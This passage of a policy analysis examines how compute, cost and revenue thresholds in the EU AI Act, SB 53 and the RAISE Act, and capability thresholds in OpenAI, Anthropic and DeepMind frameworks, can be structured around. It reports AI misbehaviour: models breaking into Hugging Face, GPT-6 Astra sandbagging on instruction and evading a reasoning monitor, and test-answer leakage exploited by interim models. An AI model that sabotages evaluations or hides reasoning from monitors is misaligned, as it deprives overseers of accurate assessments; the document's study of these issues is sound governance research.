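The Commission reads the exclusion narrowly. Its guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) discusses a recital with an exception for purely internal use, but that exception does not cover models with systemic risk. The Commission has not settled whether a model that only helps a company's own researchers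 develop the next model counts as essential to a product.

This became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later reported that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume the Act excludes such models.

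Whether the Act covers models kept in-house also affects the counting rules. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^27 operations, keeps it in-house and uses it as the parent of a smaller model for sale. The parent's training does not count towards the smaller model's total, so the smaller model can stay below 10^25 even though its abilities come partly from a run a hundred times that size. If the Act doesn't cover the parent, the company has no systemic-risk duties for either model. It gives up the revenue from selling the parent, but keeps much of the benefit by using it to build products and speed up research.

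## US frontier model laws: 10^26 operations, cost and revenue tests

A company that trains a very large model and keeps it in-house may escape the EU's duties. Under SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, that company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts the training run. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same figure, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes. American lawmakers have kept that number in five legal texts but have repeatedly changed which operations count and what other tests a model or its developer must meet.

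### Five texts with the same number

Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the commerce secretary to require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report safety-test results and other information. This threshold was to apply until the secretary defined more detailed conditions. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that no known model had crossed it by December 2024. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025.

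A May 2024 draft of SB 1047, California's first attempt at a law, covered models trained with enough compute to match the expected performance, on common benchmarks, of a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. Lawmakers later dropped this comparison, and the final bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, asking whether the state should regulate by cost and computation or evaluate a system's actual risks.

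In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which had a similar cost test and also covered some distilled models (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). That September, California enacted SB 53, which has a test based on the developer's revenue instead of the model's cost (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) repeats California's main definitions almost word for word.

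| Text | Cost or revenue test | Fine-tuning | Distillation | Who can change the compute figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | None | Not specified | Not mentioned | Commerce secretary |
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Compute cost above $100 million | Separate test for models already covered: at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | Not named | A state agency, from 2027 |
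| RAISE Act as first signed (2025) | Compute cost above $100 million | Not specified | Covered if the parent model is covered and compute costs more than $5 million | Legislature |
| SB 53 (2025) | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Counts | Not named | Legislature, with yearly advice |
| RAISE Act as amended (2026) | Same as SB 53 | Counts | Not named | Legislature, with yearly advice |

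Both current state laws require every frontier developer to publish basic information about each new frontier model and to report critical safety incidents. A "large frontier developer", one above the revenue threshold, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise its risk assessments.

### What the cost test did

Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of a 10^26 training run at around $100 million, or $1 for every 10^18 operations. Under SB 1047 a model had to exceed both limits, so the number of operations it could use before the bill applied was

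the larger of 10^26 and ($100 million / price per operation).

If the price of computing halved, a developer could use 2 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million, so the effective compute threshold would have risen as computing became cheaper. The cost test thus answered critics who feared that a fixed compute figure would soon cover ordinary models. It makes less sense if the concern is what a model can do, because a lower training cost does not make a dangerous model safer.

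SB 1047 valued computing at average market prices for cloud services when training began, so a developer could not get below $100 million by negotiating a discount or using its own chips. But the developer estimated the cost itself, and if it could reasonably argue for a price of 95 cents per 10^18 operations, a run just over 10^26 operations would cost about $95 million and the bill would not apply.

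The first version of the RAISE Act also made its cost threshold easier to stay under, since it counted only the cost of the final training run. If a developer had spent $80 million on experiments and $90 million on the final run, its compute cost under the Act would have been $90 million.

### Fine-tuning and split projects

Biden's order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. The omission mattered little when pre-training took about 99 per cent of training compute. By mid-2025, industry observers put the share used after pre-training at 10 to 20 per cent, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and later training makes up 20 per cent of the total, the total is 1.125 × 10^26. The model then crosses the 10^26 threshold only if the later training counts.

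Pistillo and Villalobos read SB 1047 as counting fine-tuning only when the starting model was already above the threshold. Even then, a fine-tuned copy counted as a new covered model or a "derivative" of the old one only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the bill put a copy fine-tuned for $9 million in neither category, although this may have been a drafting mistake.

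Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, whether in one round or several. They wanted to exclude cheap, routine adaptation. (Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.) Their figure comes from the estimated relationship between compute and a model's prediction error. To be confident that a model has improved, they wanted to see its error fall by 2 per cent, which takes

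0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

times the original compute, or 14.4 per cent more. The 15 per cent rule would itself be a bright line. A developer that started with 9 × 10^25 operations could add 1.3 × 10^25 without any of it counting, although the total would be 1.03 × 10^26.

SB 53 instead counts "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". It protects small companies by defining a frontier developer as a company that has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. A start-up that lightly adapts someone else's frontier model therefore has no duties under the law.

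This protection leaves a gap when two companies each do a large part of the work. If one trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 5 × 10^25, the finished model took more than 10^26 operations, but neither company used that many. New York's amended law may cover some of these cases because it defines a "person" to include a group acting in concert. SB 53 doesn't define the word. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) concludes that cloud providers could probably detect developers who split a training run to avoid a threshold.

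### Reusing and expanding models

Distillation can save far more compute than leaving out the fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and two related techniques for learning from existing models can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. They suggest that a law could either cover every model whose parent is above the threshold or divide the threshold by the expected saving, which would lower it from 10^26 to 10^25 for these models.

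The first remedy has stronger evidence behind it. The savings in their examples range from 40 per cent (a factor of about 1.7) to a factor of 50. Some of the examples, including the one with the smallest saving, measure the size of the finished model instead of the compute used to train it. Dividing every threshold by ten would be too strict for some models and too lenient for others.

New York's original distillation clause resembled the first remedy. At $1 per 10^18 operations, its $5 million minimum corresponded to 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the main threshold. But the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, so a start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have had no duties. The 2026 amendment removed the clause.

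Under the current state laws, a company that trains a parent model with 10^27 operations and never sells it is still a frontier developer. If the company is also large, its published framework must cover the risks of using the parent internally. A distilled version trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is probably not a frontier model, so the company can probably release it without a transparency report. Neither law mentions distillation or synthetic data, though a court could decide that the list of operations a model's total "shall include" is incomplete.

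Model expansion adds new, untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. Pistillo and Villalobos cite savings of 20 to 76 per cent compared with training the larger model from scratch. SB 53's reference to "other material modifications" appears to prevent a developer from counting the two stages separately. If the first stage takes 6 × 10^25 operations and the expansion takes 5 × 10^25, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the threshold. If the expansion takes only 3 × 10^25, the total stays below the threshold, even if training an equally capable model from scratch would have taken more than 10^26. To cover such cases, Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^25, or to 2 × 10^25 if regulators assume the largest saving.

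### Extra computation at use

None of the five texts counts the computation a finished model uses to answer questions. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount of this computation can make up for about 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and coding, training compute can be reduced further, but only with a much greater increase in the computation used to answer questions.

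They propose converting the extra computation into an equivalent amount of training. Suppose a model took 10^24 operations to train and would normally use 10^11 per request. If its developer lets it use 10^14, a thousand times as much, a regulator would multiply its training compute by 100 and treat it as a 10^26 model.

This would be hard to apply. A customer can often choose how long a model works on a problem, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. The conversion rate also varies by task. As Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge, cost offers some protection, because a developer that uses a thousand times more computation on every request has to pay for it.

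### Seven rules for counting

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose a more general approach than patching each gap:

1. Count all the technical costs and compute a developer spends on a project, including data generation, parent models and discarded work.
2. Leave out existing resources that are openly available.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
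4. Accept reasonable estimates.
5. Require an itemised report that an outsider can audit.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which triggers the rule.
7. Update the thresholds and counting rules regularly.

The first principle would greatly change some totals. For example, the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek's V3 model leaves out the cost of training R1, a stronger model. Casper and colleagues say DeepSeek partly distilled V3 from R1.

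They add an exception to the second principle. Regulators may want to count an open resource if the same developer released it recently, for example in the six months before the new project began. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-trained model and then leave its compute out of the total. The exception would also cover a developer that publishes its own synthetic data to stay below the European threshold.

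The third principle addresses a side effect of counting everything. Suppose a developer has used 9.9 × 10^25 operations and is considering another 2 × 10^24 to train its model to refuse criminal requests. Under SB 53 this fine-tuning counts and would take the total to 1.01 × 10^26, so the developer could avoid the law by skipping the safety training.

An exemption for safety work would remove that incentive, but it would give developers a new way to reduce the total. Training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful, so a developer would want to label as much of this training as possible safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt only work that does not also improve capabilities, and would require an auditable justification each time. This approach would depend heavily on auditors' ability to resist a client's description of its own work, and imprecise accounting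 standards had the same weakness.

Under the sixth principle, exceeding either limit triggers the rule, so a developer has to get below both to escape it. Under SB 1047, getting below either limit was enough, as it was for Nvidia under the 2022 chip rule. Casper and colleagues point out that developers can trade cost against compute, since paying people to write text is expensive but takes no computation, and generating it with a model is cheap but takes a lot. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act counted only computing costs towards the $100 million limit, so money spent on human writers would not have counted.

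### A developer with $490 million of revenue

Under both current laws, a frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who directly or indirectly controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. A frontier developer with $490 million of its own revenue would therefore be large if its affiliates had more than $10 million.

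| Situation | Revenue that counts | Large developer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No affiliates | $490 million | No |
| Owns a subsidiary with $20 million of revenue | $510 million | Yes |
| Belongs to a group with $50 billion of other revenue | $50.49 billion | Yes |
| An investor with $50 billion of revenue holds 30 per cent, without control | $490 million | Probably not |

The affiliate rule prevents the simplest form of structuring, which is to move some of a developer's sales to a sister company. Investors are harder to classify because neither law defines control. According to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, SB 53's affiliates may include major investors. An investor might hold 30 per cent of a developer's shares, supply its chips and be able to veto any sale of the company. Deciding whether that investor controls the developer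 would raise the same kind of question that Meta and its auditor faced over the Hyperion venture.

New York requires large frontier developers to file a statement of ownership. A privately held developer must list everyone with a stake of at least 5 per cent, which would help officials identify affiliates. But a developer that considers itself below the $500 million revenue threshold doesn't have to file, so officials would lack the list in the cases where they might need it.

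A developer can also postpone the heavier duties by a year if it delays some of its revenue. If it expects $501 million this year, it could move $11 million of sales to January and report $490 million. Fast growth can delay the duties without any planning. A developer with revenue of $490 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not count as a large developer until the start of 2028.

A company that can afford a training run costing around $100 million would have little commercial reason to stay small for longer on purpose. Its time below the revenue threshold may still matter, because in both states only large developers face civil penalties for breaching the safety and reporting duties. A frontier developer with $490 million of revenue must report a critical safety incident, but it does not face those penalties if it fails to.

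### Regulating developers instead of models

A revenue test exempts companies that may struggle to pay for compliance, but revenue is a weak measure of a developer's resources. California's lawmakers want the definition of a large frontier developer to cover "well-resourced" companies. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and $100 million in sales can easily afford a large training run, yet it falls far below the revenue threshold.

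Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a test based on spending. Their sample definition covers a company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The rule would apply to companies instead of particular models, so it could cover risks that do not come from a single model, such as poor vetting of staff or the theft of a valuable algorithm.

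Ball and Ramakrishnan object to compute thresholds partly because it is unclear what compute should count. They ask whether a developer should count a failed run that it restarts from an earlier point, and what should count when a model keeps learning after its release. A harder case is a covered model that discovers a better design for its successor, which then needs less compute. The law could answer each question, but it would need detailed definitions for a technology that keeps changing, and companies would have reason to exploit those definitions. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that which developers lead, and how much they spend, will change more slowly than their models do.

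They also consider whether a company might divide its spending among several legal entities. Banking, labour and bankruptcy law can already treat related companies as one, and they think evasion would be obvious because the United States has only five to ten frontier developers. That seems right for a company that splits itself in two for no business reason, but a partnership in which one company pays for research and another trains the models would be harder to judge. Their definition of advanced AI research also depends on the research's aim, which leaves room to classify borderline spending as something else.

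A spending test would miss dangerous models from smaller developers, a more serious weakness that they acknowledge. If such models became common, regulating only the largest companies would not be enough.

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, had argued for compute thresholds three months earlier, in comments on the draft of California's report on frontier AI. They argued that the distinctive risks come from the models' characteristics, while the companies that make them vary considerably. Compute is easier to measure than risk, and most developers will know which side of a threshold they are on because their models differ in compute by large factors. They accepted that extra computation when a model is used weakens the measure, but argued that with the same amount of computation at that stage, a model with more training compute tends to perform better.

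These arguments support using compute as a first filter, and Arnold and Bernardo recommended combining it with tests of capabilities. The arguments are less convincing as a reason to ignore the developer, since a company with many models just below 10^26 may pose more risk than one with a single model above it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest a combined test, which would cover a company that either trained a sufficiently large model or spent enough on research. SB 53 also combines tests, but its heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue tests.

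### Updating, enforcement and pre-emption

Arnold and Bernardo thought that updating was perhaps the most important part of an AI law. They suggested regular reviews and a statement of the law's purpose to limit how far an agency could extend it. They wrongly thought that SB 1047's final text allowed updates only for inflation. It would also have let a state agency reset the compute figures from 2027.

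California lawmakers raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Instead, the state's Department of Technology must send the legislature recommended changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

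New York's new AI office, within the Department of Financial Services, will make similar recommendations starting in 2028. It can also write rules to implement the RAISE Act. These rules could clarify whether synthetic data counts, but the act does not expressly let the office change the 10^26 or $500 million figures.

In both states, only the attorney general can sue for the main civil penalties. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's amendment cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York's duties begin on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 developers still have time to restructure.

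Federal law could override both states' rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and both states may accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* noted in January 2026 that President Trump had recently issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation. Members of Congress had also introduced bills to pre-empt state AI laws, but Steptoe thought at the time that they were unlikely to pass.

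## Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

California and New York require large frontier developers to have frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, but neither state sets the level of danger that should trigger action. Each developer sets its own, usually as a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which stated safeguards apply to a model. Developers therefore have more control over the threshold than lessees had under the 1976 standard, since a lessee could influence its discount rate but could not change the 90 per cent test.

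A capability threshold works in four steps:

1. The company describes a danger, such as a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon.
2. It chooses tests that should detect the ability.
3. It judges whether the model has reached the threshold, or whether it can rule that out.
4. If the model has reached the threshold, the company applies stronger safeguards before releasing it and sometimes before developing it further.

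Better training methods can bring a capable model below a compute threshold, but they would not bring it below a capability threshold, which concerns the danger itself. A developer can count training operations but not abilities, so the third step depends on judgement.

### Three frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and one that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development too. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.)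 The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In September 2025, it added one for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", causing severe harm (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from April 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2026).

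Anthropic's thresholds used to work much like OpenAI's. For example, the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* set one at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies more on regular reports in which the company argues that its risks are acceptable. It still has thresholds, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated ones for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons.

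None of the three quoted thresholds contains a number. Words such as "many", "significantly" and "substantially" leave about as much room for interpretation as "major part" does in the 2016 US lease standard.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks like these served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, also calls for such a framework. Two of the companies have since written a second document for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published one in May that covers California's law and the EU code, and described its main framework as including practices beyond current law. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that Anthropic's equivalent was weaker than its main policy and had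 no binding provisions on internal use. If only the second document is legally enforceable, a company could break the commitments in its main framework without breaking the law.

### Choosing and scoring the tests

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its assessment of the model shows how much can depend on scoring. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it can give meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known threat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four sets of questions about laboratory work that serve as a proxy for this ability. OpenAI set three of the indicative thresholds at about the 80th percentile of experts' scores, and the fourth at the score that the experts' most common answers would receive.

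| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's raw score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra refused some of the questions because OpenAI had trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Its raw scores passed two of the four thresholds. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which raised the total to three, and treated the model as High as a precaution. A company that wanted the lower rating could have used the raw scores and called the evidence evenly split. The 80th percentile is also about as arbitrary as the lease accounting threshold of 75 per cent of an asset's life.

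OpenAI changed some of its tests too. For the Critical level in biology, it retired two of its three tests and added three new ones, for which it found thresholds "difficult" to set. A company could replace tests shortly before a rating to get the result it wants, much as retailers stayed under the 75 per cent test by giving their shops long lives. Here the change made no difference, because Astra was below the threshold on all six tests, old and new. One of the retired tests was also faulty, because a variable name revealed that each question had a single correct answer, and some interim versions of the model had inferred this.

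### Effort, timing and the meaning of "ruled out"

A test shows only what the testers managed to get a model to do. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound, because better prompts, more time or further training might bring out more. Suppose a model can carry out a certain attack once in 20 tries. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.95^10, or 60 per cent, so ten failures are weak evidence that it lacks the ability. To be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below 5 per cent, a tester needs

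number of failures in a row = log(0.05) / log(0.95) = 58.4,

which means 59. A developer that stops at ten can truthfully report that it saw no success. Lessees had a similar advantage under the 1976 standard when they did not learn the lessor's interest rate. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by a research group that evaluates AI models, found that 12 company policies covered how the company would update them, but only seven covered how it would draw out a model's abilities.

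A model can also distort its test result by deliberately answering badly. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and the model's accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of them in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it underperforms by choice, but OpenAI concluded that the company would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. Lease accounting does not have this problem, because a contract cannot affect the calculation of its own present value.

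Companies also have some choice over when they test. Early tests can miss abilities that later training adds, but if a company waits until late in development, its staff may already have worked for weeks with a model that needed stricter security. Timing also matters in lease accounting, as with Meta's unrecorded Hyperion leases.

Finally, a company has to decide how much doubt to accept. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, a model could keep the weaker safeguards only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. The phrase is as vague as "reasonably certain" in the lease standards, but uncertainty has the opposite effect. A lessee that is unsure whether it will renew leaves the later rent out of its liabilities, whereas Anthropic had to use the stricter safeguards if it was unsure whether a model was far enough from the threshold.

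### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic applied that rule when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic training make the weapons in question, but it said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It therefore introduced its stricter level of safeguards, ASL-3, which included tighter security for the model's weights and programs to screen conversations for weapons-related content. This was the reverse of structuring, because Anthropic accepted the extra burden before it had proof that the model had reached the threshold.

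Eight days before the release, Anthropic loosened the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, broadly employees with access to systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that a company should not lower a requirement at the last minute to meet it.

A late change with a known date is some evidence of structuring, and this is the clearest such change in the three episodes. But Anthropic was about to apply the standard for the first time, which is when a company is most likely to discover that part of it is impractical. The timing alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

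Anthropic also judged that Opus 4 had not reached a higher threshold for autonomy. In a later pilot review, METR received the unpublished internal evidence behind that decision.

A separate problem with the safeguards looks like a simple error. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, then revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Classifying the model correctly had not been enough, because one of the safeguards that the classification should have triggered was not fully working.

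### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's models were improving quickly at hacking by late 2025. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a set of hacking exercises in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out. So far this resembled Anthropic's decision on Opus 4.

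The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) in any model rated High for cybersecurity. The group said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex with that rating but without the safeguards, and had therefore broken SB 53, which requires a developer to follow its own published framework. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that combined strong hacking ability with the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged from proxy tests that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second ability, and said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

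OpenAI had written the ambiguous passage itself, and it interpreted the passage in its own favour. Meta also had to interpret a vague test when it decided that it did not control the Hyperion venture, but FASB had written that test and an outside auditor reviewed Meta's conclusion.

Deliberate structuring is possible, since a narrow reading let OpenAI take credit for a cautious rating while avoiding part of the burden that came with it. Poor drafting is also plausible, because a company that only wanted to avoid the burden could have tried to justify a lower rating. The best evidence would be an internal document from before the release that shows how OpenAI's staff understood the passage at the time. Critics had noticed weaknesses in the framework much earlier. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expressed concern about the thresholds, "especially for cyber", and argued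 that the framework was not much of a commitment because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

### GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) dates that conclusion to the night before. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it released the model two days later.

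The published evidence was strong but did not exactly match the threshold's wording. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control. However, the threshold refers to "many" critical systems. Irregular, a security company, tested the model for OpenAI, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI could have used that result to argue for a lower rating.

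Instead, OpenAI accepted considerable burdens. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, partly because other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it monitors. A high rating has some commercial value because it advertises how capable a model is, but a company structuring around the threshold would have avoided that rating.

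The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, later tested the rating independently. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which the institute built without deliberately planting a way in. The results below are from *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

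| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The results fit the second part of the threshold, an end-to-end attack on a hardened target, better than the part about many real systems. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the network had no security team watching it and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, which is the right way to measure the underlying ability but makes the test a poor guide to how much the public version will help a criminal.

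Irregular and the institute got different results on hardened targets, perhaps because they used "hardened" differently or gave Astra different amounts of time. OpenAI's threshold does not define the term, so neither result establishes exactly where the threshold lies.

OpenAI could release a model rated Critical as long as it judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful cyber requests designed to get past its safety training, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had other protections for the requests that got through, and at first it limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. But the framework does not specify how many harmful requests may succeed. Under the 1976 lease standard, classifying a lease largely settled its accounting, whereas OpenAI still had to make its most important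 judgement after classifying the model.

### Rewriting the thresholds

Unlike a lessee, an AI company can change the rules that apply to it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from its tracked risks because, OpenAI said, persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but he thought OpenAI was still responsible for the danger that the old Critical threshold had covered, a model able to convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief.

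OpenAI had rated several recent models Medium for persuasion, one step below the level that would have blocked their release under the old framework. The change removed a threshold that later models might have reached, although there is no public evidence that OpenAI made it for this reason. Google DeepMind added its manipulation threshold five months later. OpenAI has also brought back harmful manipulation as a risk category in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for regulators.

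In the 2025 revision, OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Such a clause means that weaker safeguards at one company can lower the requirements at another, which could not happen between two lessees under the same accounting standard.

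Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Since 2023 it had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Calvin writes that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. According to Mowshowitz's summary, chief executive Dario Amodei defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility. The company had also argued that stopping alone would do little good if its competitors carried on.

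That is a serious argument about competition, but it applied equally when Anthropic made the promise. The change also went further than structuring, which leaves the rule in place. Anthropic removed the consequence that had made crossing its thresholds burdensome. In return, it committed to publishing risk reports and to outside review, which resembles accounting's move from fixed tests towards explained judgements.

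By July Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of its policy, less than five months after version 3.0. By comparison, FASB took about two and a half years to amend its 1976 lease standard four times. Some later changes made Anthropic's policy more precise. Its August report includes new definitions of two thresholds, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes the new wording as more specific. More specific wording makes a threshold easier to check but can also make it easier to stay below.

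Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision mostly added requirements. It introduced Tracked Capability Levels alongside the critical ones in some areas and raised a security standard. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considered the revision an improvement overall, but found the new section on governance thin and criticised the company's continued reliance on internal judgement.

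OpenAI is rewriting its framework again. In August 2026 it said the framework needed to cover training as well as release and to reflect the abilities of future models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the decision to Astra and the Hugging Face break-in. Rewriting the rules just as a model reaches the highest threshold invites suspicion, although OpenAI rated Astra under the existing wording and the changes it had announced by then made its controls stricter.

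### What outside reviewers could check

Anthropic has opened its risk reports to some outside scrutiny. METR first reviewed the February 2026 report's claim that there was very little risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. By May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version and had already taken the expected changes into account.

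In October METR published a review of a different claim, that as of July the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. If they are right, Anthropic's conclusion could become false as its models improve, without its reports showing the change.

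The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication, whereas a company cannot veto its auditor's objections to its accounts. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers say they did not change any conclusions.

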